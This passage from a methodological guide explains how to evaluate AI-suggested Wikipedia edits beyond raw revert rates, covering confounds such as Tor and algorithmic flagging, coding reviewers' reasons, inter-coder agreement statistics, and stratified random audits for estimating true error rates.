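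The safest comparison uses one language edition and a period in which its rules stayed the same. If a trial on English Wikipedia ran through March 2026, its evaluators should report the results before and after 20 March separately.

### Acceptability and accuracy

Some editors would say that reverting accurate AI text is not a mistake. Volunteers decide what belongs in Wikipedia, and if they have decided against AI-written text, a revert correctly shows that the edit was unacceptable.

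Wikipedia's essay on large language models gives a reason for this view that applies whether or not a paragraph is accurate. It describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to "clean up after them". A chatbot can produce a paragraph with six footnotes in seconds, but a volunteer may need an hour to check it, even if every sentence turns out to be right.

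This is a good argument for treating the revert rate as a measure of acceptability, which a team needs to know before it offers a tool to English Wikipedia. It doesn't make the revert rate a measure of accuracy. The guideline's stated reason for the ban is that LLM text often violates core content policies, so patrollers who revert text because an AI wrote it are predicting that it has other faults.

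They will often be right. When Wiki Education checked articles that its detector had flagged, more than two-thirds contained claims that the cited sources didn't support. But in early 2025, Wiki Education didn't consider the use of AI a problem as long as the content was accurate, because other editors could fix the style. Under that policy, a reviewer would have kept the accurate text and fixed its tone.

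The argument about acceptability also holds only if the reverted text came from an AI. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that some people write like LLMs, and it requires evidence beyond style for sanctions. Patrollers may well revert an edit on weaker evidence, because reverting is a much smaller step than blocking its author.

Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of LLMs could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. How many of a reviewer's accusations are false also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, and a reviewer judges 90% of each kind correctly. The reviewer identifies 45 of the AI-written articles and wrongly suspects 95 of the 950 human-written ones, so people wrote about two-thirds of the suspected articles.

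Patrollers usually do better than this because they start with articles that already look suspicious. But when someone mistakes human writing for AI text and reverts it, the revert is not evidence of how acceptable AI text is, and it inflates the revert rate of the evaluator's comparison group.

### Edits made through Tor

Wikipedia also has a long-standing rule against edits that come through the Tor network. Tran and colleagues counted 45,130 bans between 2007 and 2018 on Tor's exit nodes, the computers that connect its traffic to websites. Tor appeared in the stated reasons for 77% of the bans, and vandalism in fewer than 2%. The researchers found 11,363 edits made through Tor despite the block.

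As described in the previous section, editors reverted 41.1% of Tor users' article edits and 35.2% of first-time editors'. But on average, Tor users' edits added more text that survived the next few revisions, and graders who couldn't see who had made each edit judged fewer of them damaging. This suggests that editors reverted some edits because they came through Tor.

To test this, one of the researchers read the edit summaries for 4,972 reverts of Tor users' work. Of these reverts, 57.3% had no summary. Of the 2,124 that had one, 162 (7.6%) gave a reason connected with Tor, mentioning things like proxies, bans, "sock" accounts (extra accounts that one person uses to deceive others) or the editor's failure to log in.

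If 7.6% of the unexplained reverts had the same motive, and all of those edits would otherwise have stood, the Tor users' revert rate would fall from 41.1% to about 38.0%, closing roughly half the gap with first-time editors. The true share could be higher, because someone who reverts Tor edits on sight may not bother to explain. It could also be lower, because patrollers ask other unregistered editors to log in too, and some of the 162 edits were presumably bad.

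The study's figures also support a more ordinary explanation, that much of the gap came from disputes in which Tor users were trying to undo someone else's work. Tor users often reverted other people, and only 29.4% of those reverts stood, compared with 63.8% of reverts by first-time editors. Among edits that did not revert anybody, editors kept 63.8% from Tor users and 64.7% from first-time editors, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

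An evaluator who finds that editors revert AI-suggested edits more often than similar edits should also check, before blaming hostility to AI, whether people are using the tool for a kind of edit that reviewers often revert anyway, such as deleting other people's sentences. If the gap disappears when the evaluator compares edits of the same kind, hostility probably explains little of it.

An edit's origin could still matter more for AI than it did for Tor. A reviewer could recognise a Tor edit only by knowing that its internet address belonged to the network, but an edit made with one of the Wikimedia Foundation's tools carries a tag that everyone can see.

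### New editors and flagged edits

Editors may also react differently to AI-assisted work depending on who publishes it. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) reports interviews with 16 editors who had used LLMs for their edits when Wikipedia had no settled rules on using them.

The experienced editors mostly said that others approved of their edits. One had used ChatGPT to copyedit a section somebody else had written, and the section's author said the result was better than anything he had seen before. Another, with more than 159,000 edits, said nobody had noticed his use of LLMs, because he rewrote the output heavily before publishing.

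The newcomers described rejection. One who had made about ten edits posted a draft article and immediately received a message saying it looked LLM-written and the community didn't want such material. Editors criticised another newcomer's articles as promotional and essay-like. A third removed all of his ChatGPT text after an editor identified it.

Much of this difference may be due to quality. The newcomer who removed his text said he hadn't known which parts to filter out, even after several readings. The Descartes pilot supports this explanation. The same model wrote all the suggestions, but graders gave higher marks to the ones experienced editors had chosen.

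But quality doesn't explain everything the editors reported. One had seen people severely criticise an article for being AI-generated, and thought that editors sometimes attacked good work once they knew its origin. An editor with 20 years' experience had been furious at being falsely accused of using AI. The experienced editors may also have been better at hiding the AI's role. It's unclear from the interviews how much each factor matters, because they rely on 16 people's memories and the researchers did not compare the actual edits.

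Add a link could provide a cleaner test on wikis where both new and experienced editors use it. The edits are small and standardized, so evaluators could compare links of the same kind on similar pages. Suppose graders find that 5% of the links are wrong in both groups, but reviewers revert 8% of the newcomers' links and 3% of the experienced editors'. Link quality wouldn't explain that difference. Patrollers might be catching more of the newcomers' real errors, which would explain some of it, so evaluators would need to look at reverts of correct links separately.

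Software also influences which edits patrollers check. ORES, a machine-learning system that the Foundation introduced in 2015, estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging. It used features of the text, such as swear words and words missing from the dictionary, and of the editor, such as whether the account was new. According to Tran and colleagues, earlier research had found that ORES was biased against unregistered and inexperienced editors.

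ORES, at one of its recommended settings, would have sent 520 of 847 Tor edits to a human reviewer. People had already graded these edits and had judged 206 of the 520 damaging, so about 60% of the flagged edits were sound. A patroller who trusts the flag too much could revert many good edits.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) measured the effect of such flags by comparing edits with scores just above and just below the thresholds at which Wikipedia's software flags an edit. Edits on either side of a threshold should be almost equally good, so a sudden jump in reverts there must come from the flag. Patrollers reverted flagged edits more often, and the effect was especially large for established editors. One likely reason is that patrollers were already watching newcomers closely, so the flag mainly drew their attention to people they would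 otherwise have trusted. Other editors were also less likely to undo a revert if the software had flagged the edit, which is some evidence that the additional reverts were not simply careless.

If a wiki changes its flagging thresholds during a trial, the revert rate may change, and by different amounts for new and established editors. Random assignment ensures that both trial groups face the same thresholds, but not that their edits receive similar scores. A fluent AI-written paragraph contains few spelling mistakes, so a system like ORES might pass it while flagging a person's clumsy but accurate sentence. The AI text would then have a lower revert rate partly because fewer patrollers looked at it.

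### Disputes over content

On political articles, editors can revert an accurate and well-sourced sentence because they think it gives one side too much space. A Wikimedia Foundation analysis of articles related to an election gives an idea of how many reverts fall outside the obvious cases:

| | English | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 31,723 | 1,166 | 329 |
| Reverted edits | 6,040 (19.0%) | 218 (18.7%) | 41 (12.5%) |
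| Edits rated low quality | 303 | 121 | 36 |
| Low-quality edits reverted | 247 | 84 | 23 |
| Other edits reverted | 5,793 | 134 | 18 |

On English Wikipedia, 96% of reverted edits were not rated low quality, though many of them surely had faults. Only about 1% of English edits received that rating, compared with more than 10% in the other two languages, so it covers only the worst English edits. The other 96% of reverts are probably a mixture of disputes, poor sourcing, clumsy writing and real errors that were hard to see.

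Revert speed separates obviously bad edits from other reverted edits. The median time to revert a low-quality edit on English Wikipedia was 3 minutes, compared with 4 to 5 hours for all reverted edits. Speed doesn't help distinguish a dispute from a subtle error, though, because a reviewer needs time to recognise either.

In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) read and classified more than 1,700 edits to American politicians' pages from the 2024 presidential election cycle. Only about 1% contained overt misinformation, and these more often involved biased language than wrong facts. If misinformation is similarly rare in the articles the Foundation studied, it can explain only a small part of a 19% revert rate.

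The same researchers used a model to estimate each edit's risk of being reverted. The risk rose sharply around major political events and was higher on the pages of Republicans, especially Donald Trump's, than on those of Democrats. A suggestion tool could therefore look worse only because its trial coincided with an election or because it sent people to a few contested pages. Administrators often respond to such periods by preventing new accounts from editing the page, which would lower the revert rate by keeping out the edits most likely to be reverted.

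Revise Tone is likely to provoke this kind of dispute, since it asks newcomers to remove praise someone else wrote. Suppose a newcomer deletes the word "heroic" from an article about a general. An admirer puts it back the next morning, and a third editor deletes it again that evening. The newcomer's edit counts as reverted within 48 hours, although the page ended up with the newcomer's wording. Checking which wording is on the page after 30 days would reveal cases like this. The talk page may show whether editors reached an agreement or one side gave up.

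### Good edits removed along with bad ones

Restoring an old version or using rollback can remove good edits along with bad ones. If a newcomer adds a correct AI-suggested link and then writes a joke further down the same page, a patroller who rolls back the joke removes the link too.

The page history usually shows how many edits a revert removed, which gives a range for the share of edits that reviewers deliberately rejected. Suppose editors revert 60 of a tool's 1,000 edits, 42 of them individually and 18 as part of a series. If a revert of a single edit is always deliberate, reviewers deliberately rejected between 4.2% and 6% of the tool's edits. To narrow the range, an evaluator can read the 18 cases and check whether anybody later restored the AI-suggested edit.

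Reviewers can also revert a good suggestion because it shares an edit with a bad one. An Add a link edit often contains several links. Suppose each edit contains four, 12% of links are wrong, and the errors are independent. Then all four links are right in 0.88⁴, or 60%, of edits, and the other 40% contain at least one wrong link. If reviewers notice every wrong link and always revert the whole edit, they remove 40% of all links although only 12% are wrong, so 70% of the links they remove are correct.

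The 40% revert rate in that example is accurate for edits, since every reverted edit did contain an error, but it is not the model's error rate for individual links. With one link per edit, the same model and reviewers would produce a revert rate of 12%. A team that changes the number of links per edit can therefore expect the revert rate to change even if the suggestions stay the same.

Some reviewers remove only the bad link, while others check everything else the newcomer has published. If a patroller finds one wrong link and then reverts the newcomer's edits on five other pages, each revert removes a single edit and looks deliberate. Several reverts by the same patroller in quick succession suggest that the patroller may not have judged each edit separately. Evaluators should check whether the patroller spent long enough on each page to have read it, although a quick revert might still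 have been right.

### When editors and outside raters disagree

Someone has to judge that an edit had no fault before its revert can be called a non-error revert. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2026) tested how well language models apply Wikipedia's rule on neutral writing and found that experienced editors and ordinary readers can reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence.

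Researchers took 200 biased passages that Wikipedia editors had already corrected and asked GPT-4 to make the original versions neutral. They used four versions of the instructions, which produced 800 rewrites. GPT-4 changed about 14 words per passage on average, while the editors had changed about 4. The editors deleted more words than they added, and GPT-4 did the reverse.

The researchers found that the AI removed 79% of the words that editors had removed (recall), but that editors had removed only 37% of the words that the AI removed (precision). If the editors' version is the standard, the AI found most of the problems but also made many unnecessary changes. In one passage, the editor had deleted only the word "unfortunately", and the AI deleted it too but rewrote much else.

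The researchers then showed 147 people recruited online some of the original passages, each with an editor's version and an AI version. The participants didn't know which was which. They judged the AI version more neutral about 70% of the time. They also judged it more fluent in 65% of comparisons for one method of instructing the model and 57% for the other.

Neither group is a perfect judge. The participants were not chosen for their experience of Wikipedia, and the AI's improvements to grammar may have influenced their views on neutrality. Unlike patrollers, they also didn't have to check whether a source supported the words the AI added. But the editors' versions were sometimes worse than the AI's. One passage said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is an even stronger claim, while one AI version used "claims to treat".

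GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably be better at changing only what is necessary. When the researchers told GPT-4 to do this, its precision with the simpler of the two methods rose from 37% to 47%, although its recall fell from 77% to 67%. But a better model wouldn't remove the disagreement about how much an editor should change.

Suppose a newcomer publishes a long AI rewrite and a patroller reverts it as unnecessary. Readers who prefer the new wording would say the revert doesn't show that the edit was wrong. An experienced editor might defend the revert because the rewrite added claims that someone would have to verify and replaced another volunteer's sentences for no good reason. Evaluators should decide whose standard applies before sorting reverts. People judging accuracy and compliance with Wikipedia's rules should know those rules and have the sources in front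 of them. Ordinary readers can better judge whether the new wording is easier to understand.

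## Reading the reasons reviewers give

A team can't tell from a revert rate alone what to change. If reviewers keep removing links to the wrong article, the developers can improve the model, but a more accurate model won't help much if reviewers object to AI text on principle. Many reviewers explain their reverts, and sorting the explanations into categories gives a rough idea of which problem a tool has.

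### Where reviewers leave reasons

The edit summary of the revert is the first place to look, but reviewers also leave reasons elsewhere:

| Place | What it usually contains | Who tends to write there |
|---|---|---|
| Edit summary | A few words about one revert | The person who reverted |
| Article's talk page | A longer argument about content, often after a second revert | Editors who already follow the article |
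| Warning on the newcomer's talk page | The rule broken, in stock wording | Patrollers, bots and people using patrolling software |
| Cleanup tag | A problem that nobody has fixed yet | Editors who specialise in that problem |
| Declined draft | A reason from a fixed list, sometimes with a comment | Volunteers who review new drafts |
| AI noticeboard | Suspected AI use, often across many edits by one account | Editors who look for AI text |
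| Report button in a tool | A fault in a suggestion | The tool's own users |

Some of these complaints don't involve a revert. An editor who adds a cleanup tag leaves the text on the page, so the edit still counts as standing. A declined draft never becomes an article. People who used the report button in the Descartes pilot mostly complained about suggestions they hadn't published. These complaints can't explain a revert rate, but the cleanup tags can help evaluators find missed errors.

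One noticeboard report can explain many reverts. In March 2026, editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind for making LLM-generated edits across a range of articles, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. A patroller who acts on such a report may revert 20 edits without mentioning the report in any edit summary, so evaluators should search the noticeboards for the account's name.

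Edit summaries are the easiest of these sources to collect automatically. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[WE1.5.3] Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* describes a dataset of one month's edits that the Foundation's researchers built in 2025. It includes the comment on each revert and any links in the comment to policies and similar pages. Because the researchers' program looks for links, it works in many languages. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration*, staff planning new prompts for newcomers also considered counting the warning templates on newcomers' talk pages, but they expected talk page messages to be harder to measure.

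Sometimes the person who published the edit has also left a reason. 林 reports that English Wikipedia's visual editor now warns people who paste chatbot text and asks those who keep the text to say why. Comparing their answers with the reviewers' comments could show whether newcomers misunderstand the rule or disagree with it.

### A coding scheme

Social scientists call this kind of sorting coding, and each category a code. For each revert, the coder collects the AI-suggested edit, the revert, both edit summaries and whatever the reviewer wrote on the talk pages or noticeboards in the following week. The coder then assigns one or more of these codes:

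| Code | What the reviewer objects to |
|---|---|
| False | A statement is untrue |
| Unsupported by the source | The cited source doesn't contain the claim, or there is no source |
| Wrong link or context | A link goes to the wrong article, or the text is about something else |
| Tone | The wording is promotional or reads like an essay |
| Formatting | The markup, layout or number of links is wrong |
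| Rule against AI text | An AI wrote it |
| Distrust of the editor | The person has a bad record or a suspected motive |
| Dispute | The reviewer wants different content, or a discussion first |
| No reason | The comment is blank, automatic or as uninformative as "rv", short for "revert" |

Several of these codes match complaints about LLMs from editors interviewed by Zhou and colleagues. The editors mentioned an overly positive tone and invented facts and references.

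The coder needs to see the edits because a summary can misdescribe them. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) describes a bot with a bug that made it remove references under the summary "Rescuing 1 sources". People's summaries can also mislead. In *Wiki-Pie*, Hwang and TeBlunthuis (2026) give the example of an edit with the summary "update refs" that added new information from sources already in the article.

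Earlier research mostly classified edits in general. *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (Yang, Halfaker and colleagues, 2017) defines 13 intentions behind edits, developed with Wikipedia editors. Some fit reverts well. "Verification" includes removing unverified text, "point of view" includes removing bias, and "wikification" includes removing unnecessary links. But apart from fighting vandalism, the categories describe what an editor is trying to do to the article, so none covers distrusting a newcomer or objecting to AI. If a reviewer removed an accurate paragraph because it was AI-written, an evaluator using these categories unchanged would have to label the removal "other" or guess.

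### Three invented summaries

Suppose an AI-suggested sentence states that a bridge opened in 1978, and a reviewer reverts it with the summary "source gives 1987, not 1978". This revert gets the code "unsupported by the source" rather than "false", because the reviewer has only compared the sentence with the source, which may be wrong.

In another case, a newcomer accepts a suggested link from the word "mercury" in an article about thermometers, but the link goes to the planet. A patroller removes it with the summary "rv overlinking", Wikipedia's term for adding too many links. The stated reason belongs under "formatting", but the edit shows a wrong link. Coders should leave the stated reason as it is and record the fault they can see in a separate column. A team that read only the summaries might suggest fewer links instead of fixing where they go.

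The summary "rv AI slop" is harder to code. It names the text's origin, so "rule against AI text" applies. "Slop" is an insult and may not refer to a particular fault. The reviewer might have checked three footnotes and found that none supported the text, or might have recognised a chatbot's phrasing and stopped reading. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* advises editors to treat such phrasing as a possible sign of deeper problems and to deal with those problems, but the summary is too short to show whether this reviewer did.

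The word "AI" might also be a complaint about style. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging text as AI-generated with 74 survey responses from students in Vermont. The students thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, while the editors gave reasons such as "too enthusiastic" and "extreme promotional tone". The researchers argue that people often call a text AI-generated because it doesn't suit its setting. So a Wikipedia editor who writes "AI slop" may well mean that the paragraph reads like an advertisement, but a coder who added the label "tone" on that basis would be guessing.

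The surrounding discussion can show which labels apply. If the reviewer later wrote on the talk page that the second footnote was about a different battle, the coder adds "unsupported by the source". If the reviewer wrote nothing more, the coder uses only "rule against AI text" and notes that the reviewer stated no fault. "Distrust of the editor" doesn't apply, because the comment is about the text.

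### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the same sample independently, since a scheme that only its inventor can apply isn't much use. Simple percentage agreement can look impressive by accident, especially for rare codes, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each coder applied the code at random but at the same rate as before. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

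Suppose two people code 200 reverts. Both use the code "tone" for 30 of them, each uses it alone for another 10, and neither uses it for the remaining 150. They agree on 180 of 200, or 90%. Each used the code for 20% of the reverts, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69.

When a code is rare, two coders can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero. In *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), two people judged 100 edit summaries from English Wikipedia. They agreed 98% of the time about whether a summary was inappropriate, but kappa was −0.01. The figures imply that each coder marked one summary as inappropriate and that they marked different ones, so they agreed only on summaries that neither had marked.

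Hwang and TeBlunthuis used another statistic, Gwet's AC, because most edits in their data didn't involve the policies they were studying. For the two coders who never agreed on an inappropriate summary, the basic version of Gwet's AC would be about 0.98, which makes the coding look almost perfect when the previous statistic made it look worthless. It is safer to publish the counts as well, including how often both coders used each code and how often only one did.

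Some codes are also harder to apply than others. Yang and colleagues gave four students three hours of training and had them label about 5,000 edits. Agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.89 for vandalism and 0.80 for verification, but only 0.63 for point of view and 0.39 for clarification. An evaluator should expect more trouble with "tone" than with "unsupported by the source", and report agreement for each code separately. If labelers keep confusing two codes, it may be best to merge them.

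### Letting a language model code the rest

Once people can apply the scheme consistently, a language model can code thousands of reverts. Hwang and TeBlunthuis are developing a process in which three research assistants independently code 200 edits. The team measures their agreement, discusses the disagreements and rewrites the written rules and the model's prompt, then starts again with a new sample. After five rounds on Wikipedia's verifiability policy, agreement was 0.94 on whether an editor had referred to the policy and 0.92 on whether the edit had put it into practice. After four rounds on neutrality, the figures were 0.79 and 0.71.

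The best model tested on verifiability, Qwen-2.5-72B, had an F1 score of 0.90 for recognising references to the policy and 0.77 for recognising edits that put it into practice. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. These are preliminary results from an older open model, and newer ones would probably do better. Evaluators should still test whichever model they use on human-coded reverts that were not used to write the prompt.

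The test results can also be used to correct the totals. Suppose the model assigns the code "unsupported by the source" to 30% of reverts. In a random test sample, the code is correct for 80% of the reverts the model assigns it to, and the model finds 60% of all the reverts that should have it. The true share is then about 0.30 × 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or 40%.

For reverts, the prompt should also let the model answer "no reason" and tell it not to infer a motive from the edit alone. The prompt for sorting edits into themes in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) includes a category for edits that don't fit any of them. The coders in the *Edisum* study thought a model could describe what had changed in at least 96 of 100 edits from the before and after text. Both thought it could also give the reason for the change in only 8 edits, and at least one thought so in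 28. The sample left out reverts, as The Signpost notes, and the reasons for those are probably even harder to infer. Šakota and colleagues excluded reverts from their training data because the reasons usually lie outside the edit.

A keyword search is cheaper than a language model, but it misses many relevant edits. Hwang and TeBlunthuis estimate that about 18% of edits improve verifiability, and that only 30% of those refer to the policy, even indirectly. A search can also match the wrong comments. *Societal Controversies in Wikipedia Articles* (2019) describes a method that discards vandalism partly by looking for "vandal" in the comments on reverts, which would also discard a revert with the comment "not vandalism, but unsourced". Yang and colleagues' classifier did worse with comments alone than with only the other information about the edit and its author, and did best with both.

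### Blank and stock reasons

The biggest gap in the data is unexplained reverts, which made up more than half of the reverts in the Tor study. Some explanations are missing because of the software. Rollback doesn't ask for a reason, and in 2024 someone complained on the talk page of Wikipedia's *Edit summary* help page that one way of adding a short description in the Android app had no place for a summary.

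Other summaries contain words that the editor didn't choose. When somebody blanks a page, the software may fill in a description, and Wikipedia's *Automatic edit summaries* help page warns readers not to treat it as evidence of the person's intent. The default text of an undo shows only whose edit the reviewer removed. Coders should put all of these under "no reason".

One remedy would be to require a reason. An undated design proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would stop people from publishing an edit without a summary. A Phabricator planning task about bias in ORES includes a proposal to give editors a "why" menu, because people revert for many possible reasons and the data record only whether they did. A menu would make coding the reasons much easier, but a busy patroller may pick the first option. Wikipedia once offered mobile users buttons with ready-made summaries. In 2015, an editor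 on the talk page of Wikipedia's *Canned edit summaries* suspected that people thought they had to choose one and picked at random, and argued that no summary was better than a misleading one. A menu with a clear "prefer not to say" option would avoid some of this.

Even experienced editors give less informative reasons as they settle into a routine. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 11,882 cleanup tags that editors placed on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026. Only 52 of the 2,717 tags placed before December 2025 (2%) had a reason, compared with about 65% of later tags. The reasons then got shorter: 63% to 78% of tags had a reason of at least four words in January and February 2026, but only 20% to 26% did in August and September. By then, many editors just linked to the AI noticeboard.

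Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that mentioned a feature of the text, such as its vocabulary or formatting, fell from about 80% to under 20%. The drop could be entirely due to a change in how editors filled in the form, but an evaluator might take it as evidence that chatbots had learned to write like Wikipedia editors. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, and the new habit appeared in their reasons about two months before it spread to others. Evaluators who code reverts should check whether the results change when they leave out the most active reviewers or count only one reason per reviewer each month, as these researchers did.

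### Rules that are easy to cite

A reviewer who has several objections will often write down the one that is easiest to defend. Wikipedia's help page on edit summaries tells editors to cite the relevant policies and not to target other people, so a patroller who distrusts a newcomer will probably write "unsourced" instead. Any breakdown of reasons is therefore likely to undercount distrust. For English Wikipedia edits since March 2026, it may also overcount "rule against AI text", because anyone who dislikes a paragraph and suspects a chatbot wrote it now has a rule to cite.

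The Foundation had the same difficulty measuring how often editors revert newcomers for copying protected text. Its analyst searched for copyright terms in the summaries of reverts from January to July 2025 and found them for 1% of reverted additions of new content, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[BASELINE] What percentage of edits are reverted because of copyvio risk?*. The analyst couldn't tell whether copyright problems were rare or reviewers didn't mention them. Editors reverted 0.61% of all new content with such a comment on Chinese Wikipedia and 0.12% on German Wikipedia, but this difference too might reflect different habits of writing summaries.

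An editor's repair can sometimes show more about what was wrong with a sentence than a comment does. *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia* (2021) infers the problem from the fix. If the editor added a citation, the sentence needed one, and if the editor removed a loaded word, the sentence wasn't neutral. A full revert doesn't show which part was the problem, because it removes everything. But if the reviewer later adds a corrected version of the sentence, the difference between the two versions may show what the objection was.

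### How much silent reverts could change the result

Suppose reviewers revert 1,000 AI-suggested edits and explain 400 of the reverts. For simplicity, each explained revert has one main reason. "Content" covers the codes for false statements, unsupported claims and wrong links, and "style" covers tone and formatting.

| Main reason | Explained reverts | All reverts, if distrust or disputes are the most common reason for silent ones | All reverts, if silent ones are mostly about content |
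|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 200 (50%) | 350 (35%) | 650 (65%) |
| Style | 80 (20%) | 170 (17%) | 170 (17%) |
| Rule against AI text | 80 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 110 (11%) |
| Distrust or dispute | 40 (10%) | 280 (28%) | 70 (7%) |

Reviewers may not bother to explain why they removed an obviously wrong link, or they may stay silent because their real reason would sound rude. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the 600 unexplained reverts, content problems could account for 20% to 80% of all reverts. Publishing only the 50% from the explained reverts would hide this range.

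Asking reviewers can narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator, with the community's agreement, asks the people behind 100 randomly chosen silent reverts for their reasons within a few days, while they still remember. Eighty reply, and 40 of those name a content problem. Content problems then explain between 40% and 60% of the silent reverts, depending on what the 20 who didn't reply would have answered, and so between 44% and 56% of all 1,000, before allowing for sampling error. The reasons given may still be more respectable than the real motives, since few people will tell a researcher that they reverted a newcomer without reading the edit.

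## Measuring the true error rate with a random audit

Reviewers' comments mostly explain reverts, so they contain little information about faulty edits that are still standing. Estimating how many there are requires checking edits that nobody has complained about. An audit checks a random sample of both reverted and standing edits, and a few hundred checks are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

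### Deciding what counts as an error

Auditors should write down their definition of an error before they see any edits, because the result can depend heavily on it. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a researcher checked 51 newly cited claims by editors with fewer than 10 edits. The cited source fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The rest cited sources that were in other languages or that the researcher couldn't open. Without those claims, the error rate is about 31% if partial support is acceptable and 63% if it isn't.

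Sources often support only part of a claim, because the claims had 4.5 components on average. For example, one claim was that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands on a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm the signing but omit the year, or give the year without confirming that the band was among the first. The team could count an edit as faulty if its source contradicts the claim or omits the claim's main point, and record missing details separately. It could then report a strict and a lenient error rate.

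Different definitions of an error probably explain much of the gap between published figures. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, used a language model to split sentences from about 1,500 biographies into very small claims and compare them with the cited sources that anyone can read online. Those sources didn't support about 27% of the claims in the body of the articles. But Alaexis, in *AI Source Verification*, the page for a volunteer-made checking tool, reports a real problem in only about 1 in 20 to 50 references. Neither figure is specific to AI-written text, so an audit needs a comparison group of similar edits made without AI, judged by the same rules.

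Auditors of Add a link need a different definition, one that covers whether the link goes to the right article and whether the site's rules allow it. For any tool, they should also record whether the fault is in the part the AI supplied or flagged, because newcomers can change other text in the same edit.

### Drawing the sample and hiding the outcome

The evaluator sorts the edits by whether they were reverted or standing at the end of the observation window, then draws a random sample from each group. If another editor reverts a standing edit during the audit, it stays in the standing group.

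Judges who know that an experienced editor reverted an edit will probably look harder for a fault. They may also be stricter if they know an AI suggested it. The live page history shows both the revert and the tool's change tag, so judges should work from copies that show the sources and the text before and after the edit, but no account names, edit summaries or tags. Mixing in the comparison edits helps hide which ones an AI suggested. A chatbot's style may still reveal which edits are its own, so the team should ask the judges at the end to guess each edit's origin. If they guess well, the team should say so in its results.

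For text with citations, the judges have to open each source and find the relevant passage. They need access to paywalled articles and books, because edits they can't check make the result much less precise. If they sample 200 standing edits, find 12 faulty and can't check another 20 of them, the share of faulty edits in the sample could be anywhere from 6% to 16%.

Two people should judge each edit independently. When Walden and colleagues labelled 160 claims themselves, two people judged each claim, and their agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.54). If two judges disagree, they can show each other the passages they relied on. If they still disagree, a third person can decide. The team should keep the original verdicts so it can see how much of the result depends on close calls.

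Since the judges work from copies, someone else on the team can correct the live pages as soon as the judges confirm a fault. At 15 minutes per check, two judges per edit and 250 edits, the audit takes about 125 hours, not counting the comparison group.

### Working out the error rate

Suppose a tool has produced 2,000 edits and other editors have reverted 100 of them, a revert rate of 5%. The judges check 50 of the reverted edits and 200 of the standing ones:

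| | Reverted | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Edits in the group | 100 | 1,900 |
| Edits checked | 50 | 200 |
| Faulty edits found | 40 (80%) | 12 (6%) |
| Estimated faulty edits in the whole group | 80 | 114 |

The estimated error rate is (80 + 114) ÷ 2,000, or 9.7%, almost twice the revert rate. Dividing the 52 faulty edits by the 250 checked would give 20.8%, which is too high because the judges checked half of the reverted edits but only about a tenth of the standing ones. Multiplying each group's error rate by the group's size corrects for this.

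Reviewers reverted 80 of the estimated 194 faulty edits, or 41%, and 20 of their 100 reverts removed sound edits.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another. Its square is:

SE² = *W*ᵣ² × *p*ᵣ(1 − *p*ᵣ) ÷ *n*ᵣ + *W*ₛ² × *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) ÷ *n*ₛ

*W*ᵣ is the reverted edits' share of all edits, *n*ᵣ is the number of reverted edits checked, and *p*ᵣ is the share of those that judges found faulty. The other three symbols are the same quantities for the standing edits. Here the first term is 0.05² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.000008, and the second is 0.95² × 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200, or 0.000255. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.2 points, or 3.0 after a standard correction for checking a sizeable part of a small set.

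About 97% of the uncertainty comes from the standing edits. Each faulty edit in the standing sample represents 9.5 edits in the full set, while each one in the reverted sample represents only two. If the judges had found 16 faulty standing edits instead of 12, the estimate would have been 11.6%. Checking the other 50 reverted edits would hardly narrow the interval, and halving it would take more than 600 checks of standing edits.

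The 41% figure is also uncertain because it depends on the number of missed errors. The sample contained only 12 faulty standing edits, so reviewers might have caught anywhere from about 30% to 55% of the errors. A team that cared only about the overall error rate would do best to check about 20 reverted edits and 230 standing ones. Checking 50 reverted edits gives a better estimate of how often reviewers remove sound work, though even then the 20% figure could be off by about 8 points.

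### Oversampling quiet pages and recent edits

Missed errors are likely to be concentrated on pages that few people read, so it makes sense to check a larger share of the edits there. Suppose 400 of the 1,900 standing edits are on quiet pages and 1,500 are on busier ones, and the judges check 100 from each group. They find 21 faulty edits on the quiet pages and 2 on the busier ones. The estimated totals are then 84 and 30 faulty edits, which again add up to 114. The judges still check only 200 standing edits, but the 95% interval for the tool's overall error rate narrows from 3.0 to about 2.5 points either way. The team also learns that about a fifth of the standing edits on quiet pages are faulty.

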